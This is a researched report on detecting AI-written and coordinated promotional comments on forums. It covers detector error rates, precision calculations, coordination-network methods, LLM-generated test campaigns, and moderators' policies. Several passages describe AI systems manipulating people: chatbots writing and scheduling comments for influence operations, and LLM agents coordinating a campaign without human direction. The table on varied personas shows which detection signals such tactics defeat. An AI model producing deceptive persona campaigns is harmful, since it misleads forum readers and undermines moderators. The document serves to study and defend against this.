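The figures are a best case, because Jabarian and Imas chose a separate threshold for each detector and kind of text, using the same texts they then tested it on. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, on a scale from 0 to 1. A moderator can't tune a detector this way, because nobody has labelled the forum's comments. Originality.ai missed at most 4.4% of Claude Opus 4's texts of any kind with tuned thresholds, but 37% with a single threshold of 0.5. Pangram depended on tuning much less. At 0.5 it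 wrongly flagged none of the human texts and missed between 1.3 and 2.7% of the AI-written ones, although most of these were long. The samples of very short texts were small, with 67 Amazon reviews and 30 restaurant reviews.

Epoch AI tested more recent versions of the three commercial detectors, from June 2026, on texts by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It compared these texts with 495 passages that 99 well-known writers wrote before 2022. When the models answered a plain request, the detectors missed at most 1% of their texts. When the models imitated a particular writer, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Pangram missed 4% and Originality.ai 19% of the imitated blog posts, which are closer to forum writing than the imitated fiction and scientific papers.

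Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. The results for Pangram and GPTZero are reassuring, but their actual false positive rates could still be about 0.6%. The passages were all about 500 words long and written by professional writers, so the test doesn't measure how often these detectors would flag a forum member's short, hurried reply.

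General-purpose chatbots now detect AI-written text about as well as specialised products. Desai and colleagues gave chatbots a text and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. On 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts that were entirely AI-written, the same share as Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram flagged none. Older chatbots were much less accurate. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o from 2024 correctly judged who had written the wording 55% of the time, against 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Chatbots can also be cheaper, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costing $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram $376.

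One member of the team works at Pangram, but the comparison hardly favours the company. The more serious limit is the length of the documents, which averaged 751 words. They came from collections of essays, news, fiction and similar writing, with no forum comments. The language models that Zhou and Zhan used as judges did barely better than guessing, or worse, but they were small open models judging very short posts. Nobody has separated the effect of the stronger model from that of the longer text.

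### Messy texts and unclear labels

Human writing on the web is messier than the writing in most tests. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* measured false positives on English pages from before capable chatbots existed, so every flag was an error. A free, downloadable version of Pangram's classifier flagged 5.2% of pages on .com sites and 2.2% on .edu sites. Binoculars flagged 3.0% of .com pages and 4.9% of .edu pages. These rates are many times higher than the 0.01% that Desai and colleagues report for human texts, partly because their count excluded damaged web text, such as old pages to which someone later added an AI-written summary.

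A forum moderator could use the same method by running a detector on comments that members posted before November 2022 and calculating the share it flags. That share would be a false positive rate for the forum's own slang, spelling and typical comment length. It would not reflect changes in the membership since then, such as more people writing in a second language.

How well a detector works depends heavily on what counts as AI-written. The datasets that Desai and colleagues used count any text that has passed through a language model as AI-written, even though the lightest edits changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold. The strongest chatbots labelled 77 to 81% of the texts with human ideas and AI wording as AI-written. A moderator might consider these labels correct if the forum bans AI wording, but false accusations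 if it bans only invented opinions. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that false positives remain a major problem under some definitions, even for Pangram, and recommends building and testing detectors for one specific use.

Detection is also uncertain when software has rewritten AI text to look human, because a detector that resists one rewriting program may fail against another. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all AI-written texts after one such program had altered them. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested a different program and reports that Pangram's average score fell to between 0.03 and 0.04.

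The companies' own claims sound better than most of these results. Pangram reports in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* that its false positive rate on academic essays is 0.004%, or one in 25,000. Student essays are long and fairly formal, so even if this rate is accurate, it may not apply to forum comments. Originality.ai reports in *AI Studies* that it detected all 1,000 texts in a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The test included no human texts, so a program that labelled everything as AI-written would have scored the same.

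### Precision on a real forum

Precision, the share of flagged comments that are AI-written, follows from the base rate b, the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f:

precision = (b × t) ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all comments that the detector correctly flags, and the denominator is that share plus the share it wrongly flags.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 comments are AI-written, a base rate of 2%, which is close to Pangram's figure for Reddit replies. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% flags 180 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 98 of the 9,800 human comments. Precision is 180 ÷ 278, or 65%, so a person wrote about one in three of the flagged comments. If the true positive rate falls to 30%, perhaps because the comments are short, the detector flags only 60 AI-written comments, along with the same 98 human ones, and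 precision drops to 38%.

| AI-written comments among 10,000 | True positive rate | False positive rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 200 | 30% | 1% | 60 | 98 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 20 | 90% | 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 200 | 90% | 0.01% | 180 | 1 | 99% |
| 200 | 99% (Pangram, Amazon reviews under 50 words) | 1.9% | 198 | 186 | 52% |
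| 200 | 22% (Binoculars, 50 tokens) | 4.9% | 44 | 480 | 8% |

The same detector can be useful on one forum and harmful on another, depending on how much of the content is AI-written. In a technology subreddit where one post in ten is AI-written, about the share Siege Media found, nine flags in ten would be right. In a hobby forum with 20 AI-written comments among 10,000, genuine members would have written most of the flagged comments.

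When AI-written comments are rare, a detector's false positive rate matters more than its true positive rate. If 2% of comments are AI-written and a detector catches 90% of them, most of its flags are correct only if it wrongly flags less than about 1.8% of human comments. Pangram's false positive rate on very short Amazon reviews was almost exactly at that limit, though it caught nearly every AI-written review. That rate is based on 67 reviews, so the real one could easily be half as high or twice as high.

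Jabarian and Imas advise users to decide the highest false positive rate they can accept, then set the detector's threshold to stay below it. Of the detectors they tested, only Pangram could meet a limit of 0.5% without missing many more AI-written texts. A volunteer who uses a detector only to choose which accounts to review first could accept a much higher rate than one who automatically removes flagged comments. Janga and Zhan recommend against making any decision about an individual based only on a short-text detector.

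Errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. The detector is likely to keep flagging someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's, so the 98 wrongly flagged comments could come from a dozen members. This is a problem for combining several comments from one account to gain certainty, because the errors would not cancel out.

### AI-written is not the same as promotional

The calculation so far counts a flag as correct if a language model wrote the comment. Precision is far lower if a flag is correct only when the comment was planted. Nobody has measured how many planted comments a typical forum contains, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 40 of the 200 AI-written comments are planted and paid people wrote another 40 planted comments themselves. A detector that identified AI authorship perfectly would flag all 200 AI-written comments, but only 40 of them (20%) would be planted,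 and it would miss half of the 80 planted comments.

With the more realistic rates of 90% detection and 1% false positives, the detector would flag 278 comments, of which about 36 would be planted, a precision of 13%. Of the other 242, 144 would come from people who had used a chatbot but had nothing to sell, and 98 from people who had not used one.

Training a classifier on promotional posts would not close this gap. The classifier could learn to recognise enthusiastic product language, but enthusiastic customers use that language too. Developers would also need examples they knew were planted, and these are scarce.

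Dawkins and colleagues see AI text detection as only one piece of evidence and recommend combining it with information about accounts and the networks between them.

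## Finding accounts that act together

A single short comment gives a text detector little evidence, but a promoter who runs several accounts posts many comments. Combining the detector's results for one account's comments helps to show whether a language model writes them. Comparing accounts can show that they do not act independently.

### Adding up the flags on one account

Suppose a moderator runs a detector on 20 comments from every account and looks into any account with three or more flags. The detector flags 30% of AI-written comments and 1% of human ones, a plausible result for short comments. If its errors are independent, so that one flag does not make the next more likely, then:

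chance of three or more flags = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰ − 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ − 190p²(1 − p)¹⁸

Here p is the chance of a flag on any one comment, and the three subtracted terms are the chances of no flags, one flag and two flags. For an account that posts only AI-written text, p is 0.3 and the result is about 96%. For a human account, p is 0.01 and the result is about 0.1%.

On a forum with 1,000 accounts, 20 of which post only AI-written text, this rule would pick out about 19 of the 20 and one of the 980 human accounts. Its precision would be about 95%, compared with 38% when the moderator uses the same detector to judge comments one at a time.

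The errors are not independent when a person's formulaic style keeps triggering the detector. Suppose the detector flags 20% of the comments from one in twenty human members and none from the rest. Its average false positive rate is still 1%, so a test on mixed human comments would give the same result as before. But the rule would now pick out 79% of the formulaic writers, or about 39 people, along with the 19 AI accounts. Precision would fall to 33%, lower than for single comments.

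| Account | Chance of a flag on each comment | Chance of three or more flags in 20 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Posts only AI-written text | 30% | 96% |
| Posts only text from a model fine-tuned to imitate users | 5% | 8% |
| Posts three AI-written comments among 17 human ones | 30% and 1% | 6% |
| Typical human member | 1% | 0.1% |
| Human member with a formulaic style | 20% | 79% |

In the test by Dawkins and colleagues, no ready-made detector caught more than 5% of the text from fine-tuned models at a false positive rate of 1%. A promoter could have bought the account with 17 human comments from its previous owner. Checking more comments from a formulaic writer would not help, but running the detector on comments the person wrote before ChatGPT's release would. If it flags a fifth of those too, the writer's style is the likely cause.

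### How coordination networks work

An account with many flags may belong to an honest person who always uses a chatbot, and counting flags says nothing about who else is involved. Coordination networks address that second problem. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the general method. They assume that genuine users act somewhat independently, and they treat a surprising lack of independence as a sign of coordination. In outline, an investigator does the following:

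1. Choose a trace that coordinated accounts would share, such as the same link, phrase, reply target or minute of posting.
2. Record which accounts left which traces, and drop accounts with too few to judge.
3. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is, giving less weight to popular items.
4. Keep only the unusually strong ties, and inspect the clusters of accounts they connect.

A common measure for the third step is cosine similarity. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, first weight each item that an account used:

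weight = number of times the account used the item × ln(1 + N ÷ n)

N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item, so rare items count for more. Each account becomes a list of weights, and the similarity of accounts a and b is:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

The result is 0 for two accounts with nothing in common and 1 for two that used the same items in the same proportions.

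For example, suppose 500 of a forum's 1,000 accounts have linked to a popular review site, and only four have linked to a small kettle shop. Each use of the popular link has a weight of 1.1, and each use of the shop's link has a weight of 5.5. Account A posted the popular link once and the shop's link twice. Account B posted the popular link twice and the shop's link once, and its similarity to A is 0.96. Account C also posted the popular link twice, plus one link to a different obscure shop, and its similarity to A is only 0.04. Without the weights, B's similarity to A would be 0.80 and C's would be 0.40.

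Investigators usually set a strict limit for the fourth step. For example, *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), a study of campaigns on the platform formerly called Twitter, started with 49,333 accounts that had some similarity to another account and kept only the strongest hundred-thousandth of all ties. That left 542 accounts in 11 clusters, which the researchers inspected by hand. A strict limit reduces false alarms but misses groups whose members resemble each other less.

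The method grew out of detectors that each covered one kind of trace. SynchroTrap (2014) looked for accounts that acted at the same times. Digital DNA (2016) encoded each account's actions as a string of letters and searched for long stretches shared by several accounts. Pacheco and colleagues pointed out that several of these detectors were special cases of one procedure, and tried it on five kinds of trace.

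One of the five was the account name, which Twitter let users change. Among the accounts studied, 7,879 had shared names with others. In one cluster, six accounts passed seven names among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to collect donations from both sides. The clusters contained a mix of likely bots and people, so coordination did not imply automation even then. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) later applied weighted cosine similarity to most of its five traces.

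A forum that has already identified some coordinated accounts can also search for others like them. According to *Beyond Content* (2026), a system called TrollMagnifier started from Russian-sponsored accounts that Reddit had exposed and looked for accounts that behaved similarly. It scored 97.8% on a measure that combines precision with the share of troll accounts found. That is a strong result on Reddit, but the method depends on a good starting list, and forums rarely have one for promoters' accounts.

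### Why unrelated accounts can look coordinated

Two accounts can be highly similar just because both are very active, since people who post thousands of hashtags will share many of the popular ones. To test for this, Silva and colleagues randomly reassigned items among accounts, keeping each account's number of posts and each item's popularity roughly the same. They then measured how often a pair reached its real similarity by chance. In data from a Cuban information operation, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74. Random reassignment produced a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

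The shuffling method worked much better on some operations than on others. Silva and colleagues ranked accounts in nine collections, each a mix of ordinary users and accounts that a platform had attributed to an information operation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best variant averaged about 0.75. It scored 1.0 on an operation from Venezuela but 0.34 on one from Iran, where ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the operation's accounts.

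Their filters would also exclude many forum campaigns. An account needed at least ten usable posts, which is a lot of planted posts for one forum account. An item needed at least ten accounts that used it, so the filters would have removed the kettle shop's link in the example. Only about half of the labelled accounts passed.

A dense cluster is also weak evidence. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) studied 26 labelled information operations. They searched networks built from seven kinds of action, such as sharing a link or replying to the same post, and found a group denser than chance in nearly all of them, but the group was often not the operation. When they combined all seven kinds of action, typically only 4 to 22% of the accounts their main method returned belonged to the operation, depending on what they assumed about ordinary timing.

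Their mathematics also shows why small groups are hard to find. They score each pair of accounts by how unlikely its timing would be by chance, so that independent pairs average zero. A fast search can find a small group once its average score exceeds roughly:

√(number of accounts in the network) ÷ (number in the group − 1)

In a network of 10,000 accounts, a group of 50 needs an average of about 2, which means a typical pair's timing would arise by chance about one time in twenty. A group of five needs 25, which corresponds to a chance of about one in 200 billion. If a moderator first narrows the search to 100 accounts, perhaps those that have mentioned one product, a group of five needs only 2.5. These figures are rough because the formula is an approximation for large networks, but they suggest that a campaign with a handful of accounts is far easier to check once somebody suspects a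 particular product than to find by searching a whole site.

Ordinary members also repeat themselves and one another. Graham and Carlon (2026) note in *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot* that people on Reddit post repetitively by hand as well as with software. A running joke can therefore produce a cluster of identical comments, just as a script can.

### The knife-forum study

The clearest attempt to measure hidden promotion on product forums is Vijeh's September 2026 study of knife subreddits, which traces promotion by brand name. Vijeh runs a website for knife collectors and already had software that finds the brands in each comment.

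The first attempt found nothing because it collected comments too early. People answer a "what should I buy" question over a day or two, and the program had saved most threads soon after they appeared. Vijeh went back to 3,607 older posts and downloaded their comments again, which raised the total across six subreddits from 21,673 to 51,129. A thread counted as a buying thread if its title or text contained phrases such as "should I buy" or "best knife".

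Vijeh then scored the 987 authors with at least ten comments by how often they named a brand, with extra weight for naming the same one each time, and selected the top 5%, or 49 accounts. To estimate what share of brand mentions these accounts would have by chance, Vijeh left all 1,471 mentions in their original buying threads and randomly reassigned the authors' names 1,000 times. Frequent posters still receive many mentions under this method, but they no longer favour particular threads.

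The 49 accounts wrote 11.3% of the mentions, against 7.9% expected, a difference of about 50 comments. For one brand, the 5% of accounts wrote 31% of the mentions, against 8% expected.

Vijeh had listed beforehand the expected signs of a paid campaign, including young accounts, hidden histories and activity confined to knife forums. The accounts did not fit this pattern, as their Reddit histories were 4.5 years old and spread over 66 subreddits, the same as in a comparison group. This weighs against cheap throwaway accounts but does not rule out payment. One seller that Vijeh quotes advertises old accounts that it prepares for weeks before they first mention a brand.

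The concentration also has simpler explanations. Some members mostly answer buying questions because they enjoy it, and they will name brands more often than members who post photographs. Vijeh's score apparently counts comments in buying threads too, so it may partly select people for the habit that the test then detects. The 31% figure also concerns a single brand, and a search through many brands will usually turn up one with a few very loyal fans. Vijeh rightly concludes that the data can show concentration but not its cause, because a devoted customer, an employee or a paid poster could each produce it. Anyone can recompute the buying-thread figures from the published data, but not the comparison of account histories, because Vijeh withheld the usernames.

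### Campaigns written by a language model

Researchers can test a detector properly only if they know which accounts are coordinated. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) ensured this in *TeleTwin* by creating the campaigns themselves. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. A language model wrote posts for 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, and the researchers added these to the collected data without publishing them. Each invented channel had ordinary news comments written in an imitated style and a few messages promoting a fictional story.

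They tested five signals on 20 kinds of campaign, again on the scale where 0.5 is guessing.

| Signal | Where it worked | Where it failed or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect on copied messages | 0.36–0.53 when each channel had its own wording |
| Same link | Perfect when the messages shared a link | No use without one |
| Same minutes of posting | 0.95–0.97 when the channels posted almost together | 0.42–0.54 when they posted hours apart |
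| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 on reworded stories with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 on vague stories; 0.63 with only five channels |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 when each channel pushed the story four times a day | 0.87–0.94 when each did so once a day |

The last signal uses software that turns each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so a paraphrase or translation gets numbers close to the original's. It detected campaigns split evenly between Russian and English as easily as those in one language.

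Despite scores of 0.87 and 0.94, the detector had a precision problem. In the quiet campaigns with one message a day, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, catching 80% of the campaign's channels meant also flagging 16.6% of the real ones. The wrongly flagged channels mostly relayed the same news agencies, and the share flagged ranged from zero for Israeli channels to 30% for one group of political commentators. On a product forum, members who all repeat the same press release or review could be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

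Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulation in which the language model played the ordinary channels as well. All five signals failed there because the simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did, so the campaign no longer stood out. The researchers suggest that real platforms could move in this direction as more honest users write with AI. Some ordinary channels in the simulation also repeated the planted story, and the detector flagged several of them as part of the campaign. Readers who believe a planted recommendation and pass it on could attract suspicion in the same way.

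The test is a limited guide to forums. A Telegram channel posts far more than most Reddit accounts, which gives a detector more to compare, and the invented channels had only two weeks of history. Real campaigns may also be cruder than the ones in the test. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) covers 734,173 coordinated accounts in Japanese-language posts on X and found mostly commercial content and simple automation. X had already suspended 96.79% of the accounts. But crude accounts are the easiest to find, so the study can't show how many careful ones it missed.

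### Four accounts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in January 2026, admits only AI agents, which are programs that act on a person's behalf. Since AI writes nearly everything there, AI authorship is not evidence of coordination, and researchers need other signals. The agents' independence was doubtful from the start, since the security company Wiz found that the supposed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts.

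Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts had written 131,399 of the 405,707 comments collected up to 5 February, or 32.4%. Li collected only some of the site's comments, however. Members posted about 3.86 million in the first two weeks, and the four accounts' known comments make up about 3.4% of that total.

Timing gave the best evidence that the four accounts belonged together. At least two of them commented on each of 877 posts, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Of their comments with a usable date, 99.8% were posted on 5 February. Short gaps alone could come from unrelated programs that all watch for new posts and answer immediately, and Li compared the gaps with random arrivals rather than with other fast programs. But four unrelated owners would be much less likely to flood the site on the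 same day.

Li reports that the four accounts' share of comments then fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. Part of that drop may come from a change in how Li collected the data. Up to 5 February, Li collected every comment possible, but afterwards favoured posts with many comments. The four accounts had mostly replied to new posts with few upvotes, so the later data could have missed some of their activity.

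Li measured how similar in meaning each account's comments were to one another, on a scale where 1 means identical. The four accounts averaged 0.157, against 0.258 for other busy accounts, so their comments were unusually varied. Comments from different accounts within the four had a similarity of 0.160. Li takes this as a sign of either several operators or one who deliberately varied the text. The second explanation fits the numbers well, because if a single system supplied all four accounts, comments from different accounts would be about as similar as comments from the same one. A figure for pairs of unrelated accounts would help settle the question, but Li gives none.

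Other Moltbook accounts were easier to connect. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched for identical posts, accounts active in the same ten-minute windows, numbered names and agents that replied to themselves. It found one message, a command for creating a cryptocurrency token, 2,411 times under 136 names. The posts had an average score of only 1.3, so the repetition did not win them many votes.

A third study, *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026), tried to measure whether coordination gets posts more attention. It counted a post as coordinated if several agents commented or voted on it almost simultaneously soon after it appeared. Such posts received about six times as many early interactions as similar posts without a burst. Some of this difference comes from the definition, because a post that attracts many agents at once is already getting attention, whether or not anyone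 arranged it. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are not verified cases of coordination.

### What AI providers can see

Forum moderators see finished comments that seem to come from different people. A company that runs a chatbot used to write them can also see the requests, the drafts nobody posted, and which customer account sent the requests. If one customer asks for a question about kettles and then for six replies in different voices, the company can see that the replies are connected before any of them is posted.

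OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, publish reports on networks they have banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes an operator that sold political influence campaigns. The operator used Claude to manage more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share. These decisions would leave no trace in the wording of the comments, but they were visible in the operator's requests to Claude.

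OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) links one banned network to a marketing company in the Philippines, which mass-produced short comments in support of the country's president. Another network, probably from China, used ChatGPT to write critical comments about a Taiwanese game and then an article about the backlash against it. Its operators also had ChatGPT draft an internal performance review describing how they ran the campaign. OpenAI compared this review, which a forum moderator could not have obtained, with the network's behaviour on social media and found that they matched.

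These cases were political, although commercial firms ran two of them. A marketing agency that asks for 50 product comments could be preparing posts that disclose the client. A provider cannot tell from the requests alone where the text will appear, so it has to look for the published comments.

Providers also cannot see a campaign when the promoter pays people to write or runs a downloadable model on its own computers. Antonakaki and Ioannidis wrote all their test campaigns with an open model on one rented or owned processor. The providers' published reports describe only networks that the companies caught and chose to write about, so they give neither a true positive rate nor a false positive rate.

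### How varied personas affect each signal

A persona is an invented identity with its own background and way of writing. Giving each account a different persona makes a campaign look like many unrelated people, but it affects some signals of coordination much more than others.

| Signal | Effect of varied personas |
|---|---|
| Same phrase or text | Largely disappears. In the Telegram test, the detector for identical text did no better than guessing on persona campaigns, although 3–6% of the planted messages were exact duplicates. |
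| Similar meaning | Survives if the accounts repeat the message often, and weakens if they seldom do. |
| Same link or reply target | Unaffected, since the accounts still point to the same place. |
| Same minute of posting | Unaffected, since it depends on the schedule and not on the voice. |
| Flags from a text detector | May survive if one model writes for all the personas. |
| Account history | Looks more varied from outside, but a long profile can contain claims that do not fit one person. |
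| AI provider's records | Can become clearer, because the customer has to describe the personas to the chatbot. |

The entry on text detectors is based on another result from the Telegram simulation. The model imitated 100 real channels, using eight posts from each, and a simple classifier still distinguished its posts from the real ones with a score of 0.96. But the researchers had trained the classifier on the same model's output, which a forum could not normally do.

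Accounts may also coordinate without a common script. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) simulated a campaign in which AI agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. The more the agents knew about the operation, the more they coordinated, with no human directing them. Investigators looking for one person's schedule or template could miss such a group, but its members would still share the hashtag.

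An advertising campaign similarly has to name its product, or at least lead readers to it, whatever personas it uses. Moderators can start by looking for these references, although honest customers name the product too.

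## How moderators respond

The clues that connect accounts are often spread over many subreddits and weeks, but a volunteer moderator usually has to judge one comment in one subreddit. For example, a kitchen forum moderator might have to judge a reported comment that praises a kettle by its exact model name. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 Reddit moderators about judging comments that might be AI-written.

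### From report to appeal

A comment reaches the moderators' queue when a member reports it or a filter catches it. The usual filter is AutoModerator, a bot that moderators program to look for particular words or patterns. In 2026 Reddit added Rules Hub, which uses a language model to check whether a post breaks the intent of a rule. According to Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, moderators choose whether Rules Hub flags, holds or removes the post, and they can try a rule on old posts first. More than 700 communities had helped test it by August, but Reddit did not consider it ready to replace existing tools in larger or more complicated communities.

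Both tools work from the text, so they are unlikely to hold the kettle comment if it is on topic and polite. Moderators may then never look at it unless a reader becomes suspicious.

A moderator reviewing a reported comment can read it and its thread, and knows how the regulars write, but can't see earlier drafts, the software that produced the text or any payment behind it. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that platforms could show how long an author spent editing a post, though they recognise that users would lose some privacy. Showing editing time could also cast suspicion on people who write in another program and paste in the text.

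The account's history might help, but since June 2025 users have been able to hide some or all of it from their profiles. Stuff (2025) pointed out that this gives trolls more freedom, because other members can no longer look through their old posts. When someone posts or comments in a subreddit or writes to its moderators, those moderators can see the person's full history for 28 days, even if it is hidden, according to the Reddit statement quoted by Social Media Today. Reddit's monthly changelogs from June to October 2026, reprinted in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), mention no change to this rule.

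The kitchen moderator can therefore still check whether the account has praised the same kettle elsewhere, but the member who reported it may not be able to. The moderator's access covers only accounts that have recently interacted with the kitchen forum, so if the promoter's other accounts post only in a coffee forum and hide their profiles, the moderator can't compare their histories.

PPC Land's *Reddit profile privacy feature enables bot farms to conceal spam operations* describes a moderator who used to warn related subreddits about spammers but can no longer show them the evidence when a profile is hidden. This moderator wants accounts to be a year old before they can hide anything, since bot farms mostly register new accounts to save money. But a commercial promoter could afford older accounts, which one shop sells for about 56 cents. Honest users also have reasons to hide their histories,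 such as another moderator who does so because people have tried to expose their identity for running queer forums.

Moderators can remove the kettle comment without proving anything about its author or giving a reason. In October 2026 Reddit began testing automatic notices to authors when moderators remove their posts by hand without notifying them. The test does not cover comments, so an honest kettle owner might never learn why the recommendation disappeared. The moderators' log now shows more of Reddit's own removals and the reasons for them.

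A moderator's ban keeps an account out of one subreddit but not the rest of Reddit. Reddit has a filter for banned people who return under another name, but moderators can't see the login data that would confirm a match. When bots using ChatGPT flooded r/AskHistorians, the moderators reported them to Reddit's staff, who stopped the attack "through whatever they do on their back end", as one moderator told Lloyd and colleagues. Moderators also try not to ban honest people, and one at r/explainlikeimfive described watching an account for a while before deciding whether to ban it.

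A banned user can appeal by writing to the moderators, which gives the moderators another 28 days' access to the account's history. A long and varied history may help a user accused of advertising, but it is weaker evidence against an accusation of using AI unless it includes comments in the same style from before ChatGPT. A moderator of r/changemyview did not trust AI detectors enough to rely on them alone and said the team always tried to talk to the user.

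### What moderators described in 2023

Lloyd and colleagues interviewed 15 moderators in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. They messaged 60 subreddits that restricted AI-generated content and also recruited through other moderators and social media. The participants ran more than 100 subreddits between them, the largest with over 32 million members. Because the researchers looked for communities that already objected to AI, the interviews show how concerned moderators worked but not how common the concern was.

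Twelve of the moderators looked for suspicious wording, and six checked the account for signs such as a sudden change in writing style. Four compared posts with how regulars write, and four looked for mistakes about subjects they knew well. For example, a moderator of the art forum r/museum would be suspicious of a mention of a 16th-century French painter nobody had heard of. These checks work better on long answers about specialist subjects than on short posts such as a one-sentence kettle recommendation.

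Six moderators pasted suspicious posts into online detectors. One at r/WritingPrompts complained that a detector had flagged every poem as AI-written because poems are short. Later tests of detectors on short texts are consistent with this complaint.

Three moderators said AI-generated content had added to their work. One at r/AskHistorians explained that a user can paste in a long answer in seconds, but a moderator has to read all of it. Seven moderators relied on members to report suspicious posts, which spreads the work but also encourages accusations. One moderator of a political forum treated such accusations as a breach of the civility rules.

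Some participants had dealt with hidden promotion. A moderator of r/CryptoCurrency had seen companies or groups use AI to write posts that looked like an ordinary user's research into a coin. A moderator of r/news described an attempt to sway opinion through accounts that had built up karma with automated comments. This moderator worried most about people with political or commercial aims and said "there has to be a lot that we're missing".

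Most participants were nevertheless confident in their methods, but the study did not test how often they were right. It lists its two r/changemyview moderators as having little concern about AI, and one of them thought trolls there were easy to spot. Yet a little over a year later, University of Zurich researchers began an experiment on the subreddit, and its moderators did not know about it until the researchers told them.

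### Rules about AI since 2023

Seven participants said they saw less AI-generated content after their communities introduced rules against it. Lloyd and colleagues caution that nobody had checked this independently. Members may have stopped using chatbots or become better at hiding their use. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive expected rules to influence some ordinary users but not bots, because bots don't read them.

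Rules about AI have become more common. In the data that Lloyd and colleagues collected in 2023, 4% of all subreddits and 20% of the largest 1% had one. *AI Rules?*, a 2024 study of more than 300,000 subreddits by two of the same researchers, found that the number with such rules had more than doubled within a year. Many of the rules concern images, so the increase is only a rough guide to how forums treat AI-written comments.

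Requiring disclosure is milder than a ban, but it depends on people admitting that they used AI. r/CryptoCurrency at first allowed partly AI-written posts if the author disclosed it. Many authors did not, the quality of posts fell, and the community decided on a ban.

In October 2026, r/opensource, a forum for freely shared software, adopted one of the strictest policies, barring projects that use AI, were made by AI or are intended for it. As Zorz (2026) reports in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, a project must also be at least a year old and have an existing community and roughly three or more contributors. The person posting it must have had an account for at least a year and contributed significantly to Reddit. Moderators permanently ban anyone who tries to post and then asks for an exception, because they expected about 20 such messages a day.

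The policy also excludes people who have nothing to do with AI. One user has maintained a package for nine years without AI but no longer qualifies because nobody else contributes to it. Finding two more contributors would be harder for this developer than buying an old account with karma would be for a promoter. The rules tell people who don't speak English to find another community, because moderators "cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI-translated". Another moderator publicly disagreed with that rule. Wolvereness, the moderator who announced the policy, admitted that there was no objective way to apply it.

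### What different bans catch and miss

Forums have tried three other approaches: r/Biohackers restricts a topic, Hacker News bans AI-written comments, and moderators using the volunteer tool Bot Bouncer share a list of suspected bots. Each approach affects some honest users and misses some planted posts.

| Policy | What it targets | Honest comment or post it can block | Planted post it can miss |
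|---|---|---|---|
| r/Biohackers: no separate posts about peptides or hormone therapy | Hidden interest, indirectly, through the topic that promoters use | A patient's question about a peptide | A brand mention under a question about vitamin D |
| Hacker News: no generated or AI-edited comments | AI writing | A comment that a chatbot corrected for a non-native speaker | Praise that an employee types by hand |
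| Bot Bouncer: bans for accounts on a shared list | Automated accounts and some fake promotion | Anything by a person on the list by mistake | A recommendation that a paid person posts by hand |

None of them targets coordination directly. Bot Bouncer comes closest because it collects reports from many subreddits in one place, but it classifies accounts individually.

### The r/Biohackers restriction

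In late May 2026, the r/Biohackers moderators confined discussion of peptides and hormone replacement therapy to weekly megathreads, single threads that collect a week's posts on a subject. PPC Land cites the companies' efforts to influence chatbots and the growing number of peptide posts as reasons. One moderator would tolerate ordinary word-of-mouth marketing but not threads that an agency had arranged from the opening question onwards.

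The moderators called their detection method "pattern recognition" and feared punishing honest members. A topic rule largely avoids that risk, since a moderator only has to decide whether a post is about peptides, without accusing anyone of lying. It may also make planted posts less valuable, because a comment in a general weekly thread has no title matching a question someone might ask a chatbot. The thread that led to the PepPal app would probably break the new rule, since its title named an experimental peptide drug.

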